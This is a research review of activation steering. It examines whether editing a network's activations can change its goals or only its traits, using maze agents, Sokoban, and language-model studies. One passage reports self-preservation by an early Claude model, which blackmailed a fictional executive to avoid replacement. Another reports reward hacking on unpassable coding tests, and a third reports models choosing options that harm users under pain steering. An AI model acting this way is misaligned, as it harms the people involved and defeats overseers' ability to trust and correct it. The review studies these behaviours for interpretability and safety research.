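In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). The signs nearly always agreed when the researchers measured the effects separately on random halves of the prompts.

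No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict a reversal. The cosine similarity between thoroughness and uncertainty is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it predicts the same effect in both directions and must be wrong about one of them. In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Reversals cannot fully explain this failure, since most pairs agreed in sign.

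Even a network that represents traits separately can produce a reversal. For example, its activations might consist of just two numbers, one for elaboration and one for doubt. The steering vector for thoroughness is (1, 0). The vector for uncertainty is (−0.5, 1), perhaps because the prompts used to build it made the model both doubtful and brief. The judge's score for thoroughness depends only on elaboration, so its weights are (1, 0). Its score for uncertainty has weights of (0.5, 1), because a longer answer has more room for caveats.

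The effect of a vector on a score is their dot product. Steering towards thoroughness changes the uncertainty score by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering towards uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.45, which predicts a decrease in both cases and is therefore wrong about the first. Yet this network stores elaboration and doubt separately, and a better vector, (0, 1), would change doubt alone. Nobody has shown that the real reversal arises this way, but the example shows that asymmetric side effects do not by themselves imply entanglement.

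### Forecasts from ordinary text

The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues relies on the same difference between the direction that produces a behaviour and the direction that reveals it. They recorded the models' activations on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers. From these they learned a linear map, W, that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. They also trained a linear probe for each behaviour, r, that predicts the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast for a steering vector v is

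predicted side effect = (W v) · r.

The researchers tested the method on steered behaviours whose measured effects they had withheld. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did almost as well on its own largest predictions, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The new method was more clearly better at ranking all of a vector's side effects, with average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working vector.

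Some behaviours respond to almost any steering vector. Which behaviour was measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered explained 5% to 15%.

Because the map and the probes come entirely from ordinary text, their partial success suggests that side effects follow relationships already present without steering. This does not show that the behaviours are inseparable, because two behaviours can occur together when the same requests call for both, even if the network could produce either one alone.

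### Side effects on safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured larger changes with more obvious consequences in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias. Three of their five methods add a vector, and the other two remove or reset the part of the activation that lies along a direction. Besides the three targeted behaviours, the benchmark's 18 datasets cover reasoning, honesty, moral judgment, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

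Entanglement here means the root-mean-square change on all datasets outside the steered category. Changes of 3, −4 and 0 percentage points give √((9 + 16 + 0) / 3), or about 2.9, although their average is close to zero. Because entanglement measures behaviour, it includes any off-target effect, whether it comes from how the network stores things or from a poor steering vector.

Steering against refusal changed social behaviours by 12.9 points on this measure and moral judgment by 9.7, but reasoning by only 0.9. Reasoning changed little whatever the researchers steered. Part of the contrast may come from the format, since the reasoning tests needed a single letter and the social tests needed free text, but the moral dilemmas were also multiple-choice and still changed. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total. These figures exclude the most disruptive settings, because Siu and colleagues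 discarded any that altered predictions on harmless instructions too much. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

Some side effects differed between models even when the target behaviour was the same. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Other side effects differed between methods used on the same model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict supplied texts less often, and another made it do so more often. Since the network was the same, at least part of that side effect comes from the vector or from how the method applied it.

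Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the kind of prompt it is meant for. This reduced entanglement in most cases but did not eliminate it. They suggest, but did not test, that the remaining entanglement may come from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap.

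### Changes that serve a goal and changes that do not

Suppose an engineer changes a shopping assistant's goal from finding the cheapest product to selling one brand. The assistant should recommend that brand more, mention its rivals less and perhaps flatter the customer. These changes serve the new goal, so a network with a perfect goal slot would show all of them. If the assistant also makes more mistakes in arithmetic or changes its opinion on taxes, the new goal does not explain those changes. Only incidental changes like these could be evidence against a goal slot, and only if the steering vector was accurate.

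As with capability loss, prompting can serve as a baseline, this time with an instruction to pursue the same goal:

incidental change = (change under steering) − (change under the instruction).

If flattery rises by 0.6 points under steering and by 0.5 under the instruction, only 0.1 of the rise is incidental. If the political score moves by 0.3 under steering and doesn't change under the instruction, the whole 0.3 is incidental. The comparison is imperfect because an instruction may have side effects of its own.

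None of the 67 behaviours in the study by Ong and colleagues is a goal, so none of their side effects can strictly be goal-serving. The nearest equivalent is a side effect that follows from the steered trait, and some clearly do. Steering towards minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92 points, and a minimal answer has little room for them. Steering towards security checks in code raised initiative by 0.92 points, but the judge's instructions define both as doing something useful that nobody asked for. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B is harder to trace to the steered trait. Steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request raised initiative by 1.09 points, although a clear explanation doesn't require unrequested suggestions.

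Shared definitions explain little of the overall pattern, since the similarity between two behaviours' written definitions had a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured side effects. Most of the couplings therefore look incidental to the trait. The main axis suggests that many of them arise because the vectors push the model towards longer or shorter explanations as well as towards the intended trait. Such vectors would be contaminated, like the ones that favoured a particular answer letter. Ong and colleagues subtracted the axis from their table of results, which cannot test this explanation. Testing it would require subtracting the axis from the vectors, steering again, and checking whether the side effects disappear while the traits still respond.

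Results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that a vector's side effects can change while its effect on the target behaviour stays the same. They steered Gemma-2-2B with vectors built from English text and tested it in English and four other languages. Each score ran from 0 to 2. The difference-of-means vector raised the target concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages, and the loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. If the concept itself had caused these losses, they should have been about the same size in both settings. Prompting for the concept also reduced relevance more in the other languages (by 0.20, up from 0.11), but it reduced fluency by less than 0.02 in either setting.

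The clearest incidental changes are in the safety results. Siu and colleagues steered Llama to answer moral dilemmas better, and two methods that succeeded also increased its social bias and made it invent more facts. We wouldn't expect either change if steering had strengthened a moral goal. But a vector built from short dilemmas may capture a way of answering dilemmas rather than a moral goal, so this is poor evidence about any goal the model has.

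An experiment could count against a slot only if it steered a goal in a task where researchers can say beforehand which behaviours help, which are irrelevant and which get in the way. The same behaviour should also help in some situations and hurt in others. For example, flattery serves the shopping assistant's goal when a customer is hesitant, but not when someone wants a refund on a rival's product. If flattery rises equally in both cases, the vector has probably strengthened a habit. Ong and colleagues' data are too noisy for this kind of test. After they subtracted each pair's average effect in Gemma-3-4B, the differences between prompt sets had a correlation of only 0.28 across repeated measurements.

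The experiment would also need several vectors for the same goal, built from different examples and by different methods. If a side effect appears with one vector but not another, it is caused by the choice of vector. If it appears with every vector that changes the goal, but not when an instruction changes the goal, that would suggest that fixed edits cannot change the goal without changing something else. An edit that adapts to each activation might still change only the goal, as it would in a network that encodes its goal as an angle.

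## Has anyone steered a goal, or only traits?

Most tested steering vectors target traits, such as flattery or terseness, and most tests check whether the model answers a question differently. Even a vector for corrigibility only changes which option the model picks when a question asks whether it would accept a new goal, and the model could pick that option without accepting the goal.

Steering could also change a motive or a plan, and either is easy to mistake for a goal. Suppose an AI agent has the goal of booking the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Its traits include how often it asks the user for confirmation. A motive, such as urgency, makes some kinds of action more attractive whatever the goal is, so an urgent agent might skip the terms and conditions. Its plan might be to book a route through Madrid. If an edit changes the plan to a route through Paris and the Paris flight sells out,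 the agent will look for the next cheapest way to Lisbon, but if the edit makes Paris the goal, it will look for another way to Paris.

Steering an agent may not change its goals. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors meant to change a tool-using agent's autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk and deference to the user. All five mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference. The vectors for persistence and risk moved the autonomy score by 1.29 standard deviations, but moved the scores they were meant to change by only 0.52 and 0.40. The agent's actions still differed between vectors. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, 5% were questions and 48% ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. These are large changes in how the agent worked,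 but they don't show that its goals changed.

Risk-taking is closer to a goal because it affects which outcomes an agent chooses. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports the reward at which language-model agents switched to a risky choice. In one task, agents under moderate steering switched gradually, starting at a reward of about 75 units, while agents under stronger steering switched more sharply at about 65 to 70. Prompts gave less control over risk-taking. Describing the agents as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them take the risk for only 20 to 25 units. Steering changed how much risk the agents took to get the reward, but they still played for the same reward.

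### A network that looks for cheese

The clearest early test of steering a goal used a much smaller system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that receives a picture of a maze and moves through it one step at a time. Another team had trained it to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

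In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start out together and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. For about 5,000 such mazes, they predicted the network's choice from the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. Greater distance on any measure made the network less likely to choose the cheese.

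An efficient planner would count the steps to the cheese and ignore the straight-line distance, because the walls determine how long the walk takes. The network seems to respond partly to the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In eleven channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether later layers use these eleven channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze, a technique called resampling. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else,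 and in 11% when it was in the same place.

If these channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been zero. A control experiment also suggests that they carry something else. Over all the open squares of 30 mazes, resampling the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it stayed the same. Resampling eleven other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese position mattered only for the chosen channels, but about 70% of the effect of resampling them remained when the position was the same. Mini and colleagues suspect that the channels they chose affect actions strongly in general. Replacing the contents of these channels probably changes more than the target.

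### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square they chose, and left the other 32,767 activations at that stage unchanged. The network often went to that square instead of the real cheese. It didn't always do so, just as it didn't always go to real cheese.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and aimed the edit at every open square in turn. For each square, they multiplied the probabilities of all the moves along the direct path from the start. Because longer paths have smaller products, they took the *n*th root for a path of *n* steps, which gives a typical probability per move:

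path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a path of ten steps, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and 0.695 means 2.6%. The network can take a wrong step and still reach the target, so these percentages understate how often it gets there, but the edits clearly give only partial control.

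Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels. The edits may also have worked less well because one high activation per channel only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces. Retargeting was less effective for squares farther from the usual route to the top-right corner. The unedited network was also less likely to follow paths to those squares, and the edit raised that likelihood at every distance.

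It is less clear that the edit changed a goal. The network may have responded as if there were cheese on the chosen square, in which case the edit changed its belief about where the cheese was, not its goal of reaching cheese. This would still count as retargeting under Wentworth's plan if later layers search for a route to whatever location the channels mark, but it would not make the network seek something other than cheese.

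### Two steering vectors for the maze

Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors by comparing two versions of a maze. The cheese vector is the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations with the cheese absent. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In their examples, the vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, so the vector is specific to the cheese's location.

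For the second vector, they altered a maze so that its path reached the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, which would be closer to changing a goal. But the corner is reachable only in the altered maze, so the vector might again change a belief.

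Each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the network more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to seek the corner. The way the researchers built the vectors may explain why. In a maze with cheese, the activations already include the cheese vector. Subtracting it leaves the network in a normal state, but adding it puts in a second copy, which no maze would produce. The corner vector is applied in a maze without a reachable corner, so adding it leads to a normal state and subtracting it does not. If this is right, steering works when it replaces one value with another that the network already uses, as it would with a goal slot.

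Combining the two working edits produced both effects at once. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable, but also redundant and distributed, because many channels carry the same information. Similarly, a company that keeps a customer's address in eleven address books can redirect some parcels by changing one book and more by changing them all. Redundancy makes a goal harder to replace, but it doesn't by itself tie the goal to the skills used to pursue it. The results also give some support to Belrose and Pope, since context determines whether the network goes for the cheese or the corner.

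How such goals develop during training is the subject of Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in new mazes. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

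If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which option the agents chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, although their training had not required this.

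Some agents went through a second stage of training with a different object as the goal. They kept some of their attraction to the first object's colour or shape, even when the second object did not share it. If the network had one slot that held one object, and the second stage replaced its contents, the old attraction should have disappeared. The result fits better with a network that holds a set of values for different features, and with training that adds to that set. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so they cannot show whether those values are stored in one place or spread across the network.

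### Changing a plan but not its purpose

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error and had no built-in planning procedure. For each square, they could read from the network's activations whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction the player would next do so. They could also read whether the player would later push a box off the square, and in which direction the next push would go.

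Together, these predictions form a plan for the whole level. The network seems to build the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it often revises a route that turns out to be blocked. It also makes better plans when the researchers force it to stand still for a few steps, which gives it more time to compute.

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The unedited network took the short route. At each square of the short route, they added a vector that represents "never", and at the start of the long route they added a vector for the direction they wanted. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. In 200 of the levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box.

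| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network had to finish the level, so each success shows that its other skills still worked after the edit. Success rates fell when Bush and colleagues made the vectors much weaker or much stronger. Adding direction vectors to more squares of the long route helped when the vectors were weak and hurt when they were strong. They attribute this to weak edits leaving the plan unchanged and strong ones pushing the activations outside their normal range. A plan stored in a replaceable form can therefore have a limited range of working coefficients, as one would also expect of a goal slot.

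Edits to the plan could even improve the network's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels that the network always failed without extra time to compute, because its first push blocked a corridor. Adding vectors for a better first move let it solve such levels without the extra time.

In all these experiments, the network kept the same goal of getting all the boxes onto the targets. Steering its goal might mean making it gather the boxes in a corner and plan how to do so efficiently. Bush and colleagues did not look for a representation of the goal itself. The network was trained on the same goal in every level, so it may not have a representation of the goal that anyone can replace, as Millidge and Wentworth would both expect.

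### Emotions and preferences in Claude

Some of the researchers on the maze project later steered language models, and they suspected that adding vectors could change the goals a model pursues. Their demonstrations with GPT-2 mostly changed the mood or subject of its text, for example by making it talk about weddings, so they did not show whether steering can change goals. Later work tested whether steering affects the choices of a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

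In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. To build a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

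The model also chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping a fraudster steal elderly people's savings. The researchers used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted scored 2465 and helping the fraudster scored 583. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector only at the words describing half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

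On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing an activity that leads another by D points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If the model had no preference between two activities, a gain of 212 points for one would raise the model's chance of choosing it from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points would lower that chance to 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how strongly the emotion's natural activation was correlated with preference before steering.

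These edits were large, at a strength of 0.5, so the vector that Sofroniew and colleagues added was half as long as an average activation at that layer. They applied it only to the description of an activity, so it probably changed how appealing that activity seemed, much as the edit in the maze changed where the cheese seemed to be. A new goal would raise the scores of some activities and lower others depending on what each one achieves, but the "blissful" vector raised the average score of whichever activities the researchers applied it to. The experiment also measured stated preferences, and the model did not have to carry out what it chose.

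### From desperation to blackmail

The same research also tested the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a scenario in which Claude acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does so. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the early version's rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

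The researchers found a similar pattern with programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could cheat by exploiting a weakness in the tests (reward hacking). Steering with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and steering with the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. Some of the extra cheating under the "desperate" vector came with composed, methodical reasoning, so a reader could not have identified the cause from the tone of the text.

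In both experiments, the situation already gave the model a goal, such as avoiding replacement or passing the tests. Steering changed how readily the model used forbidden means to reach that goal, as one would expect from a change of motive. The vectors also seem too short-lived to serve as goals by themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, and can switch from a story character's emotions back to the assistant's. A goal has to guide many steps, although a transformer could do this by retrieving information from earlier tokens.

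Moderate steering toward anger made blackmail more common, but at high strength the rate fell because the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Strong steering may have damaged the model's planning. It may instead have changed the model's goal to hurting the executive, which exposing the affair does effectively even though it does nothing to prevent the replacement. The blackmail rate can't distinguish these explanations because it would fall in both cases. A version of the scenario in which exposure helps the executive could distinguish them, because a model that wanted to hurt him should then keep the secret.

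A vector for pain allows a more direct comparison between a motive and a goal. If steering towards pain gave a model the goal of ending the pain, the model should look for relief. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that, at the main steering strength, models chose relief less often. The vector also made them choose harmful options over harmless ones, including options that harmed the user, other models or the steered model itself. General damage seems an unlikely explanation for the harmful choices, because a model with 32 billion parameters answered 138 of 200 factual recall questions correctly under steering and 137 without it.

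### Objectives in language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent of the maze experiment in a language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. A nonlinear classifier could identify what was on each square from the model's activations with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear classifier on grids of the same size. If the model stores the map nonlinearly, adding a fixed direction to the activations is a poor way to change it.

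In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was on a different square. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Replacing them in a single layer, at tokens from which the classifiers could read the map, did not change the action. Replacing the activations at the grid tokens in every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it does not reveal a separate place where the model stores its goal.

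The agent's behaviour also did not depend only on the goal in its prompt. In a version of the task with a key that opened nothing, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles Carlsmith's example of people who take a cookie when they walk past the jar. Such habits might remain even if someone replaced the agent's goal.

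Steering can produce the right action without changing the state that normally leads to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering changes the state or only the action. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed part of the state in the models' activations, but not the written text, and observed what the models did with the next move.

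In a simplified version of the task, the state is either on or off, and an edit changes it from off to on. A model that uses the edited state should then write "off" if the next move is "flip" and "on" if it is "keep". An edit that only pushes the model towards the answer "on" would produce "on" both times. In the real task, the model's next state followed from the edited one in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Language models can therefore contain a variable whose value someone can replace, with later computation using the new value, at least when training has taught them to write that variable down.

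Ordinary steering vectors did not seem to work this way. In the same task, a function vector, which summarises worked examples, produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases under the first set of rules. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that Shih and colleagues had identified as holding the state. Shih and colleagues also tested two everyday tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating from English to Spanish in a Llama model. The choice of task resembles a final goal because it determines what the model does with any word it receives, though it is not itself a final goal.

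The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in activations for the past-tense task and 26 times as long for translation. Scaled down to the size of that natural change, they had little effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with one from a model doing the intended task had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and every later one. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so other vectors may behave differently. But these cases show that a vector can make a model perform a task without recreating the state in which the model normally performs it.

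A similar test for goals would give an agent a new objective by changing its activations, then change the situation so that the objective required different actions. The experiments on language models have changed preferences between options, willingness to take risks or break rules, and the apparent position of a goal square, but they have not included this test.

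## Would a network with a goal slot give different results from one without?

Unreliable steering is evidence against a goal slot only if steering would be more reliable in a network that has one. A network small enough to write out in full shows that it might not be.

### A slot and an imperfect vector

Imagine an agent that can fetch either of two objects, A or B, and has a planner that can find a route to either one. One number in its activations, g, holds its goal. The higher g is, the more likely the planner is to aim for B. This makes g a goal slot by construction, because changing it redirects the planner without changing the planner's skills. A second number encodes caution. Caution doesn't affect which object the agent aims for, but on some maps the route to B runs along a cliff, and a cautious agent is less likely to take it.

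A researcher tries to build a steering vector for g and gets one that is slightly off. It is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true goal direction. With a coefficient of c, it raises g by 0.8c and caution by 0.6c. The log-odds of going for B become

log-odds = b + c × (0.8 − 0.6q),

where b is the log-odds before steering and q is how strongly caution counts against B on that map. The table gives the probability that the agent goes for B.

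| Map | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route (b = −2, q = 0) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Cliff route (b = −2, q = 2) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Safe route, agent already favours B (b = 3, q = 0) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

The vector works on the first map. On the cliff route, the added caution outweighs the change of goal, so the input is anti-steerable, as is any map with q above 4/3. On the third map, steering seems to do almost nothing, although it adds as much to the log-odds as it does on the first. If two-thirds of the maps are safe and one-third have a cliff, the average slope is 0.4, so the vector works on average even though a third of the inputs move the wrong way. Braun and colleagues measured similar shares in Llama-2.

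The same error also causes side effects. Suppose the agent stops at every junction to ask for permission once its caution rises by more than 1.2. This happens at coefficients above 2, but on the safe map the agent doesn't reach even odds of going for B until the coefficient is 2.5. A researcher would see performance break down before the goal changed, and might conclude that the goal and the skills were entangled. The exact vector, (1, 0), would raise the log-odds by c on every map and never affect caution.

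The formula could equally describe an agent with no slot. If g is instead the strength of a habit of turning towards B whenever B is in view, every number in the table stays the same. The two agents behave differently only when something blocks the direct way to B, because the planner finds a detour and the agent with the habit doesn't.

### Smooth steering without a slot

Conversely, steering can be smooth and reliable in a network without a goal slot. Suppose an agent has one habit that can turn it left in corridors and another that can turn it left in open rooms, each controlled by a separate number. Adding the steering vector (1, 1) strengthens both habits and raises the log-odds of turning left by the same amount everywhere. For every input, the probability of turning left then follows a perfect sigmoid as steering strength increases, although no single part of the network stores a goal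 of going left. A difference of means over equal numbers of corridor and room examples would point in this direction.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a way to find steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. The method searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) starts with one such vector, which makes a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer requests with Python code. It then searches for a vector at right angles to the first that produces similar activations eight layers later, then for another at right angles to both, and so on.

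The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be at right angles to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python, and the effect carried over to other kinds of prompt. If every vector that made the model write code showed where it stores the intention to write code, the model would store that intention in hundreds of separate places.

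In the experiment, the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, and the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. If all these vectors shared a component along a single code direction and differed only in parts that the model ignores, their average should have worked just as well as each vector alone. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but have the same first number, and their average, (1, 0), keeps it. If the layers after the edit responded linearly, averaging vectors with the same effect would preserve that effect, so these vectors must rely on a nonlinear response, such as a threshold that each can cross alone. The average of 20 equally long vectors at right angles has only 22% of their length, so it could easily fall below such a threshold.

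The new vectors were also much longer than the original, and those the experimenter shortened to the original's length stopped producing code. The post considers two explanations and accepts neither fully. The model might represent a common concept such as code in many redundant ways, so that it can use whichever interferes least with its other concepts, although 800 ways seems more than it would need. Or the vectors might be large, unnatural disturbances that happen to lead to code. Their length supports this explanation. But the search found far fewer good substitutes for a vector that made the model answer as an alien species, and it isn't clear why unnatural disturbances would be rarer for that behaviour than for writing code. One proposed test is to check whether the unsteered model's activations ever point strongly along these directions when it writes code.

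Vectors can also be interchangeable for a simpler reason, which is that adding a direction the later layers ignore leaves the output unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that if such directions exist, behaviour isn't enough to identify a unique steering vector. The proof treats the later layers as linear. In tests on two models and five traits, such as formality, adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other.

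They also compared vectors built by two different methods. The effects were similar, although the cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This second comparison is harder to interpret because two weak vectors would also produce similar scores. That may be the better explanation for the pair at −0.54, whose vectors point in largely opposite directions.

### Pathways that the network does not normally use

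An edit can work through a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when researchers copy one direction of an activation from one input to another. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is Paris and −1 when it is Rome, but it has no effect on later layers. The second could push the answer towards Paris, but it is 0 on every ordinary input.

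The Paris input therefore gives (1, 0) and the Rome input gives (−1, 0). Copying the whole activation from the Paris input to the Rome input doesn't change the answer, because the second number is still 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) turns the Rome activation into (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris" because the second number is now 1. The diagonal therefore seems to hold the answer, although the network never uses it this way.

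Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in a language model, where a direction in one layer seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so the method can succeed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations. They attribute the practical examples to the way the directions were trained and evaluated.

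A plain difference of means is less prone to this problem. In the example it is (2, 0), which does not change the inactive number because that number never varies between ordinary inputs. The risk is greater when a search optimises a vector for its effect, or when a large coefficient pushes activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common kinds of edit, including one based on mean differences, produce activations that the network does not normally have. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others can activate hidden pathways.

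It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted pathways of their own in four language models. The planted units stay at zero on every test prompt and become active only when an edit pushes the activations beyond anything those prompts produce. Switching the units off shows whether a successful edit depended on them.

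In a pronoun task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen trained a direction to reverse the answer. When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways. On a grammar task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. Checking that the edited activations looked normal would not have singled out the edits that relied on planted pathways, because on the pronoun task those edits were closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes were.

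Liu and Chen also tested the models without planted pathways. They held later neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of each edit's effect disappeared. For standard edits, including mean differences, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on abnormal activity. This is only partly reassuring because the check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range. When planted pathways used such combinations, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them.

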